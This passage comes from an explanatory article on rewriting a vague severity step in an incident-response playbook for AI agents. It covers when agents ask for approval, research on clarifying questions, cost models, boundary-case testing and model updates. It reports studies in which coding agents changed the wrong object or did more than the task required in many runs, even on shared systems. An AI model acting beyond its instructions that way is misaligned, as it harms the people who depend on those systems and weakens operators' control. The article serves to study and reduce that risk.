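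The comparison with human analysts is weaker still. The analysts have no violations in any of the 200 incidents, but the researchers had no approval logs. They inferred approvals from the tasks that analysts had recorded, so any isolation an analyst carried out counted as approved. The absence of violations therefore can't show that analysts always asked first. The models seem to have benefited too, because a proposal to isolate a host apparently counted as approved whenever the analysts had isolated it, although the prompt didn't list what they had done. This would explain why each set of 200 model plans contains eight or nine unapproved isolations, since the analysts did not isolate a host in nine incidents.

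In the billing playbook, an agent could read "isolation requires approval" as a prohibition rather than an instruction to ask for approval. It would then leave isolation out of its plan, and nobody would wake the manager who could have approved it. The instruction "ask the head of billing to approve isolation, and do not isolate before she answers" has only the intended meaning.

### Whether agents notice that they should ask

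Asking for approval is relatively easy when the playbook names the action, but an agent that doesn't know what "significant" means first has to notice that it doesn't know. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested something similar with 69 maintenance tasks, such as deleting old files or restarting a service. The researchers kept each task's environment the same and varied the instruction in 32 ways, by making the intended action or the target less clear, or by moving the action to a shared system where a mistake would spread. They ran three models in five combinations with different agent software, which let the models act without confirmation.

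The agents acted in most runs. Depending on the combination of model and agent software, they changed the wrong object or did more than the task required in 56% to 68% of the runs in which they acted, or 27% to 46% of all runs. How often they asked questions depended on what was missing. The figures below are for the combination that asked most often, Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's software for coding agents.

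| Change in the instruction | Runs in which the agent asked |
|---|---|
| Intended action less and less clear (four levels) | 30%, 34%, 63%, 50% |
| Contained system, then shared system | 42%, 47% |

Only an unclear target made all the agents ask steadily more questions. Ji and colleagues suggest this is because an agent can see several old branches or failed servers and ask which one the user means, but has nothing specific to ask about when the user's intention is vague. If so, the billing agent is more likely to ask "Which host?" than "What counts as significant?"

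It is just as worrying that, across all combinations, the agents acted almost as often on shared systems (64.0% of runs) as on contained ones (65.5%). Under the rule for isolating the billing host, an agent should need stronger evidence before it acts when a needless action would do more harm. However, the wording had only two levels of danger, so a more explicit warning might have had more effect.

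How often a model asks the user questions also depends on the software it runs in. Codex-5.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, asked in 31.8% of runs with OpenAI's agent software and in 10.5% with another program, where it more often stopped after describing a plan. Ji and colleagues suspect that a built-in tool for asking the user explains the difference.

But giving models a tool for asking people questions isn't enough. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), each programming or database task contained several obstacles, such as missing or contradictory information. Models solved 75% to 89% of the tasks when they had complete information, but only 4% to 24% when they had a tool for asking a person and had to judge for themselves when to use it.

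Models also differ widely in how readily they ask questions. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 sessions each on incomplete office tasks. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. Replacing one model with another may therefore change how often a company's agent calls somebody at night.

When Li, Wu and Meng (2026) relied on prompts alone in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, models either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to obtain the missing information. Adding "ask if anything is unclear" to a playbook may therefore not be enough. Their alternative is to train the model with two rewards. One is higher if the person's reply makes the correct answer more probable, and the other depends on whether the request was ambiguous. *HiL-Bench* also reports that training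 made a mid-sized model better at judging when to ask. Most companies can't retrain the model they rent, so it is more practical for them to specify when the agent must ask and what it must ask.

### What an answer gains

In *LHAW* (2026), Pu, Lee and colleagues removed information from tasks that models could otherwise do, then gave the models a tool for asking a simulated user who knew what was missing. The results below cover four of the five models on tasks that combine several online tools. A task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

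| Model | Complete instruction | Incomplete, no questions | Incomplete, questions allowed | Attempts with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% |

The scores for complete instructions are high partly because the researchers selected tasks that strong models could solve. The gains were much smaller on other kinds of tasks. They were 4 to 7 percentage points on office tasks. On software repairs, GPT-5.2 gained 22 points, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, which asked questions in 11% of attempts, gained nothing.

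The tasks closest to a severity step were those that lacked a rule or threshold, such as a request to list the "top" customers without a definition of "top". Asking questions raised Claude Opus 4.5's success on the online tool tasks in this group from 37% to 78%. *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization* (2026) derives a list of the information that a type of task needs. Models that used such lists to ask for missing details gained 33 percentage points on incomplete programming tasks and 14 on mathematics problems. A severity step could include a similar list of facts to obtain.

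Vague wording may also cause more failures than leaving a detail out. In a preliminary test on office tasks, Pu and colleagues either deleted a detail or replaced it with a loose expression. Gemini 3 Flash solved 29.6% of the tasks with deletions but only 19.2% of those with vague references such as "the file". The researchers suggest that agents recognise a missing detail more easily, whereas a vague reference leads them to a confident wrong assumption. With generic expressions such as "an appropriate colour", the model solved 27.5%, nearly as many as with deletions. "If significant" is more like "appropriate" than "the file", so these results are only weak evidence that removing "significant" would help.

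These gains all depend on the user knowing the answer. The simulated users could see the deleted text, but the head of billing may never have decided how many exposed records are significant. If the agent wakes her to ask for a definition, she may give it a hurried number that is wrong for the next incident. She can much more easily answer "Did you schedule a transfer tonight?" or "May I take billing offline for an hour?". Pu and colleagues found that the most common fault in agents' questions was combining several questions in one, which would be especially unhelpful to someone who has just woken up.

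### What waiting and interrupting cost

An answer loses value when the agent has already acted on an assumption. Gulati and colleagues express this as an upper limit. Let *V*(0) be the value of the missing information at the start and *C*(*t*) the share of the agent's actions up to time *t* that depend on it. If the agent cannot undo those actions, then

*V*(*t*) ≤ *V*(0) × (1 − *C*(*t*))

If 40% of an agent's work so far depends on missing information, supplying that information can have at most 60% of its original value. To measure the actual loss, researchers supplied the missing information at set points during 84 incomplete tasks adapted from *LHAW*, without waiting for the agent to ask.

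| Missing information | Never supplied | Supplied after 10% of the work | Supplied after 90% | Supplied from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal (online tool tasks) | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| Data source (online tool tasks) | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Rule or threshold (software repairs) | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.81 |

The figures are again the share of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts. Explaining the goal had lost most of its value once the agent was 30% of the way through (0.50). Supplying a missing rule still helped near the end, perhaps because an agent can correct finished code to comply with it. The groups were small, so some differences may be due to chance. When GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked questions unprompted, their first question came on average 43% and 50% of the way through, respectively, which is too late for an explanation of the goal to help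 much.

These experiments measure delay by the amount of work completed, but elapsed time also matters during an incident. Suppose the billing copy takes 20 minutes, the possible loss of 40,000 dollars accumulates evenly, the probability of theft is 0.1 and a call at night costs 200 dollars. Each minute of waiting then has an expected cost of 0.1 × 2,000, or 200 dollars. Without asking, the better action is to leave the host connected, which has an expected loss of 4,000 dollars. Asking first is therefore worthwhile if a reliable answer arrives within 19 minutes.

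If the possible loss is 490,000 dollars, each minute of delay costs 2,450 dollars. Isolating the host at once has an expected loss of 9,000 dollars, so asking first is worthwhile only if the answer arrives within about three and a half minutes. If that is unlikely, the agent should isolate the host and call afterwards. An instruction to "ask when unsure" also needs a time limit and an action for when nobody answers.

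Agents ask fewer questions when told that interruptions are unwelcome. Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 either that a supervisor was waiting to help or that the user was a busy executive whom it should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure. Over 300 attempts, it asked the supervisor 266 questions and the executive 124. Being able to ask raised its average progress through the tasks by 25.6 percentage points with the supervisor and 16.7 with the executive. An instruction such as "do not disturb leadership unnecessarily" could therefore prevent useful calls as well as needless ones.

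Frequent questions have a different drawback. If an agent with 300 alerts a day asked about 52% of them, as GPT-5.2 did in its sessions on incomplete tasks, somebody would get a question roughly every nine minutes, day and night. Ji and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that users of Claude Code approve 93% of its permission requests. Most of those requests may be harmless, but people who nearly always approve may stop reading them closely.

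*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) treats human attention as a limited resource that several agents share. In its mathematical model, an agent with no independent work left should count its failed searches to decide whether to search again or ask a person. An agent with more independent work left may do better to ask sooner, presumably because it can keep working while it waits. The billing agent could call the database team after one failed search for a migration ticket, and copy the logs to a safe place while it waits for an answer.

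## Rewriting and testing the severity step: a worked example

The billing company's playbook line still reads "Assess the severity. If significant, isolate the host and notify leadership." The rewrite below is an illustration with invented figures, and nobody has tested it on an agent.

### Closing the gaps one at a time

The playbook's author first tells the agent to rate the incident, not any vulnerability involved, and to count the harm done so far plus whatever would follow within 24 hours if nobody acted. She also tells it to assume, while rating, that the copy is unauthorised, and to record any doubt about that in a separate field, "authorised: yes, no or unknown". A rating of "medium" can then no longer mean that the harm would be huge but the copy may be a scheduled transfer.

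Next she names four dimensions: data exposed, service lost, spread to other accounts or machines, and reversibility. She limits reversibility to data and systems the company still holds. Nobody can take back records that have left the company, so every leak would otherwise get the top rating.

She also needs a rule for combining the ratings of the dimensions, and she chooses to take the highest. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) gives some support for stating such a rule. Models judged 500 new scenarios more consistently when rule sets were rewritten to specify which rules take precedence. The rewriting also added exemptions, which may account for some of the improvement. A model's overall impression can also affect its rating of each dimension. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, halved this effect in essay marking by asking about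 each dimension in a separate call.

Each level then gets a criterion. A threshold of "10,000 or more" records includes exactly 10,000, and a seven-day total catches a thief who takes 9,000 records a night. Nurses who triage patients by telephone use similar criteria. They go through a guideline's questions from the most urgent level down, and the first "yes" determines whether the caller needs an ambulance, an appointment or only care at home. In *ALLMTS*, Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 do the same triage on 566 written cases.

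| What the model worked from | Correct recommendations |
|---|---|
| Its own knowledge and definitions of the levels | 47% |
| The relevant guideline, pasted into the prompt | 90% |
| The guideline's questions, with software applying the first-"yes" rule | 95% |

The guidelines' publisher wrote the cases to test them, which probably makes the last two figures look better than they should. Still, most of the gain came from giving the model the standard.

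The author then lists the evidence to gather before rating, and she has to allow for searches that find nothing. In the triage system, anything the nurse's note didn't mention counted as absent. That worked for detailed notes, but accuracy fell to 41% and 58% on two outside sets of cases. Clinical experts thought those cases had too little detail to decide without asking another question. Janiszewski and colleagues are now developing a version with an explicit "unknown". In the billing playbook, an unknown that could make the incident "high" is enough to justify a phone call, which takes little effort, but not to isolate a host.

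Her two anchor examples fall on either side of the boundary between "medium" and "high". They differ in a single relevant fact, and each includes the reason for its rating.

The remaining questions are authority and when the agent should stop and ask. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, warns in its guidance on running agents that without clear triggers for manual intervention, operators lose time debating whether to intervene. The head of billing therefore agrees in advance to a time limit after which the agent may act without her. The company must add the same exception to any rule checker that blocks unapproved isolations.

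### The rewritten step

> **Severity step for suspected data leaks**
>
> 1. Rate this incident, not any vulnerability involved. Count the harm so far and the harm that would follow within 24 hours if nobody acted. Assume for the rating that the transfer is unauthorised.
> 2. First search the ticketing system for the account and the destination. Count the customer records sent to unconfirmed addresses in the past seven days. Check whether the transfer is still running and whether the account has logged in elsewhere.
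> 3. Record "authorised: yes, no or unknown". "Yes" requires a ticket or a database engineer to confirm the account, the destination and the date. If yes, do not isolate. Record the confirmation, check that the transfer stays within it, and end here.
> 4. Otherwise rate each row of the table low, medium, high or unknown. The level is the highest rating in any row. If a row is unknown, write "at least" before the level and name the missing fact.
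> 5. If the level is high, or an unknown row could make it high, call the duty manager now. If it is medium, open a ticket for the morning shift. If it is low, record it.
> 6. If "data exposed" is high and the transfer is still running, check whether the host is on the protected list, which includes billing. If it is, follow item 7. If not, isolate the host and suspend the account.
> 7. Call the head of the service and the database team at the same time. Ask the head of the service: "May I take the service offline now?" Ask the database team: "Did you schedule a transfer to this address tonight?" Wait up to three minutes. If neither has answered and the transfer is still running, isolate the host, suspend the account and keep calling.
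> 8. After isolating a host, ask the head of the service every 30 minutes whether to reconnect it.
> 9. If these instructions do not cover the case, or you cannot carry one out, stop and call the duty manager.
>
> *Example, high:* A support account sent 12,000 names and addresses to an unconfirmed address. Support stayed online. This is high because of the number of records, even though the service still works.
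>
> *Example, medium:* A support account sent 9,000 names and addresses to an unconfirmed address, its only such transfer that week. Support stayed online. This is medium because the total is below 10,000.

| Dimension | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data exposed: customer records in seven days | None | 1 to 9,999 | 10,000 or more, or any passwords or card numbers |
| Service lost | None | Some customers cannot use a service | No customer can use a service |
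| Spread | One account on one machine | A second account or machine | An administrator's account |
| Reversibility: data and systems the company still holds | Nothing altered or deleted | Damage, with a working backup | Damage, without a working backup |

The text is far longer than the original line, and some of its wording is still open to interpretation. It is unclear, for example, what counts as "exposed", or whether "cannot use a service" applies when pages load but take a minute.

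### The billing copy, unexplained and then confirmed

At 02:10 the agent reads the alert and runs the searches. It finds a ticket for the billing migration that gives neither a date nor a destination, so it records "authorised: unknown". The copy is still running. With 40,000 records, "data exposed" is high, and so is the severity level. The other three rows are low because billing is up, the account has logged in on only one machine, and the copy has altered nothing.

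At 02:11 the agent calls the duty manager, the head of billing and the database team. If the head of billing picks up, she decides. If neither she nor the database team has answered by 02:14, the agent isolates the host and suspends the account.

If the chance of theft on such a night is 0.1, as in the earlier calculations, nine out of ten of these isolations will interrupt legitimate work. At 10,000 dollars each, those nine cost 90,000 dollars. The tenth stops a theft four minutes into a 20-minute copy, which saves 392,000 dollars if the whole leak would have cost 490,000. If the leak would have cost only 40,000, the saving is 32,000 dollars, and the default in item 7 should be to leave the host connected when the time limit expires. The three-minute limit and the default action both depend on the company's estimate of its losses, so somebody has to revise them when that estimate changes.

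In the variant, a database engineer answers at 02:12 and confirms that her team is moving billing data from this account to this address tonight. The agent records "authorised: yes", adds her name and leaves the host connected. It doesn't rate the rows, since there is no incident. It keeps watching the transfer, because a thief could use the migration as cover. If she had said "that's probably ours", the answer would have stayed "unknown" and the clock would have kept running.

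### Cases near the boundaries

A test built from typical incidents would make almost any wording look good. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 13 models with human coders of texts. The models agreed with another person about 89% of the time when two people had agreed on a text's label, but only 66% of the time when the two had disagreed. So the company needs test cases close to its severity boundaries, which it can write by changing one fact of the billing incident at a time.

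| Change to the incident | Action the company wants |
|---|---|
| 9,999 names and addresses, no other transfers that week | Open a ticket for the morning |
| 9,000 records tonight and 9,000 last night, both unconfirmed | Call, and isolate after three minutes without an answer |
| The ticket confirms the account and date but names another address | Treat the transfer as unconfirmed |
| The copy ended before the alert | Call the duty manager, do not isolate |
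| The copied file is encrypted and the key never left the company | Not yet decided |

The people who own the decision should fill in the right-hand column before anyone runs the agent. Otherwise they may be tempted to accept whatever it does. Writing down such cases also exposes questions that the new text leaves open, such as whether the records in the encrypted file count as exposed. He et al. found that their five models mostly read rules broadly when not told how to interpret them, so an agent might well decide that they do.

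A language model can help write more cases. In *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 two versions of a policy and asked for situations that comply with one and violate the other. The billing company could do the same with the data protection specialist's and the billing manager's readings of the severity step.

Asking a model directly how ambiguous a text is worked much less well. The researchers designed some policies to sound clearer or vaguer than they were, and the direct ratings ranked these in nearly the reverse of the intended order. Simulated readers who judged concrete cases recovered the intended order, but their scores correlated only moderately (0.48) with disagreement among people on 20 real-world-style policies about campus speech. The simulated readers can help find a weak clause, but the company's own analysts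 should judge the cases too.

### Comparing the old text with the new

The company runs both versions on every case, using several models and tools that record an isolation command without carrying it out. One run per case isn't enough. In *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026), no model gave consistent results across three attempts at the same task.

Suppose one model rates a case ten times under the old text, with seven ratings of "high" and three of "medium". Ten runs form 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs. The seven "high" ratings form 21 matching pairs and the three "medium" ratings form 3, so the pairwise agreement is

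(21 + 3) / 45 = 0.53

| Split of ten runs | Matching pairs | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 0 | 45 | 1.00 |
| 9 to 1 | 36 | 0.80 |
| 7 to 3 | 24 | 0.53 |
| 5 to 5 | 20 | 0.44 |

With two ratings in use, the figure can't fall below 0.44, so 0.53 is close to the worst possible result. Dong and colleagues use a slightly different measure. If a share *x* of verdicts is positive, two independent verdicts conflict with probability 2*x*(1 − *x*). For a share of 0.7, this is 0.42, which implies an agreement of 0.58. This is higher than 0.53 because the formula treats the share observed in the ten runs as a probability, and so includes pairings of a run with itself.

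Pairwise agreement also counts a split between "high" and "low" the same as one between "high" and "medium". *Catching UX Flaws in Code* (2025), in which a model rated usability problems from 0 to 4, instead uses weighted Cohen's kappa. This measure corrects for chance agreement and penalises larger disagreements more.

The company should compare the runs' actions in the same way. If three runs write "medium" and seven write "high", all ten may still call the duty manager, for instance because the "medium" runs list an unknown that could raise the level. Ten runs can also all write "high" but differ on whether billing is on the protected list.

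To compare the texts, the company can count a case as passed if all ten runs of a model led to the wanted action. Suppose 12 of 40 cases pass only under the new text and 3 only under the old. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses McNemar's test for this kind of comparison, which is based only on the cases whose result changed. If neither text were better, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 3 would occur about 3.5% of the time. The new text is therefore probably better for cases like these, though the company should set aside some cases that nobody looks at while revising the text.

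### Why agreement is not enough

Janiszewski and colleagues also ran their triage methods ten times on the same 50 cases, with five levels of urgency. Without the guideline, the model's answers were very consistent across runs (kappa 0.89), but only 66% were correct. It got 28 cases right in all ten runs and 12 wrong in all ten, so a majority vote would not have corrected any of the 12. In the billing test, comparing the agent's actions with the wanted actions in the case table would likewise reveal an agent that isolates the host in all ten runs even though the copy has ended.

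Accuracy is also a flawed measure because it counts every mistake equally. Suppose two agents each get 90 out of 100 cases right, but the first isolates eight hosts needlessly and leaves two leaks running, while the second isolates two hosts needlessly and leaves eight leaks running. If a needless isolation costs 10,000 dollars and a leak costs 490,000, the first agent's mistakes cost 1.06 million dollars and the second's cost 3.94 million. Boundary cases are also more common in the test than in real incidents, so the company should multiply the cost of each mistake by how often it expects such a case in practice.

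The direction of the errors also matters. Feng and colleagues point out that random errors make a triage queue only gradually worse, whereas systematic overrating silently reorders it. Without a guideline, the triage model rated 44% of the 566 cases too urgent and 10% too mild. A single accuracy figure would not show this difference.

Even an average that weights errors by harm can hide a rare disaster. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) weight violations of an agent's constraints at 0.25, 0.5 or 1 according to their harm, but keep the result out of their overall reliability score. They argue that a good average should not be enough to pass an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%. The billing company could therefore reject any text under which an agent even once isolates a protected host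 without calling anyone.

### Testing again after an update

A good test result holds only for the model tested, because an update can undo behaviour that nobody wrote down. In Sunkavalli's study, 12 models, including five pairs of older and newer versions, marked 2,377 essays. In all five pairs, the newer version was noticeably harsher or more lenient than the older one, in one case by 133 points on a scale of 1,000. A shift of that size in an agent's severity ratings could move many incidents into a different severity level, even if nobody edited the playbook.

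In Sunkavalli's study, marking a fixed set of 20 essays again was enough to detect four of the five shifts, but detecting the smallest took about 100 essays. The company can keep a fixed set of cases and rerun it whenever the model, its tools or the text changes. The study is a single author's preprint about essays, so 20 and 100 are only starting points for deciding how many security cases to use. The company should also request a specific model version where the provider allows it, although this offers limited protection because one of the models in the study became unavailable halfway through. Running each case more times won't replace these checks, because averaging repeated marks made them more stable but no more accurate.

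### A team that revised its playbooks with an agent

*Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (D'Antonio and Xie, 2025) describes a 17-week trial of continuous revision on real incidents at Amazon Web Services. The trial took place in a team of eight engineers who took turns on call for a data reporting service. A runbook is a playbook for operational problems, such as a failed data import.

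For the first eight weeks, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 3.7 read each new ticket, searched the runbooks and then the logs, and posted a likely cause and recommended steps. Half of its first comments appeared within 36 seconds. The engineers made the decisions. In the remaining nine weeks, a second agent also reviewed each ticket after the engineers had closed it. It compared their actions with the runbooks, quoted the evidence for each gap and proposed new text. People reviewed every change, and in one case they rejected a proposed step because it relied on a log file that didn't exist.

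| Measure | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets | 77 | 155 |
| Runbook changes | 28 | 21 |
| Changes per ticket | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| Average days until a ticket was resolved | 4.6 | 5.3 |
| Specificity score, start to end | 0.579 to 0.576 | 0.576 to 0.569 |

The rates and averages follow from the paper's weekly figures. The discussion section mentions only 28 changes in the whole study, but the weekly counts add up to 49.

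D'Antonio and Xie are optimistic and report faster resolution, but by these figures tickets took slightly longer in the second phase, and changes per ticket fell after the reviewing agent was introduced. Neither result shows that the agent did harm. The second phase had twice as many tickets, the engineers had less time to write in busy weeks, and the most obvious gaps may already have been closed. The study had no comparison team and no record of resolution times before the trial, so it can't separate these explanations. The engineers liked the system and wanted to keep it.

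The runbooks grew by a third, from about 61,000 words to 82,000, but the specificity score didn't rise. The score is a poor test of vagueness anyway, because it gives more weight to words that are frequent in one document and rare in the others. It wouldn't reliably rise if "significant" were replaced with "10,000 or more customer records". D’Antonio and Xie are reluctant to conclude much from it. They also write that engineers with the same suggestions tended to reach similar solutions, but they didn't measure this, and they didn't test severity ratings.

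The reviewing agent would probably have missed the gap in the billing playbook, because it was told to look for procedures, tools and scenarios that engineers had used but the runbooks lacked. An analyst who decides that a copy is "not significant" and closes the alert leaves no evidence of any of these. The rewritten step requires responders to record the severity level, the row that determined it and any unknowns, so a later review could compare those entries across incidents and find the rows on which people differ.

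The billing company could easily adopt two of the team's practices. The team kept its runbooks under version control, so each change had a reviewer and a history. The company could store the severity step the same way, along with its test cases and a note explaining the choice of 10,000. D'Antonio and Xie also advise against letting an agent read its own earlier feedback, because that feedback can lead it to settle on a wrong solution.
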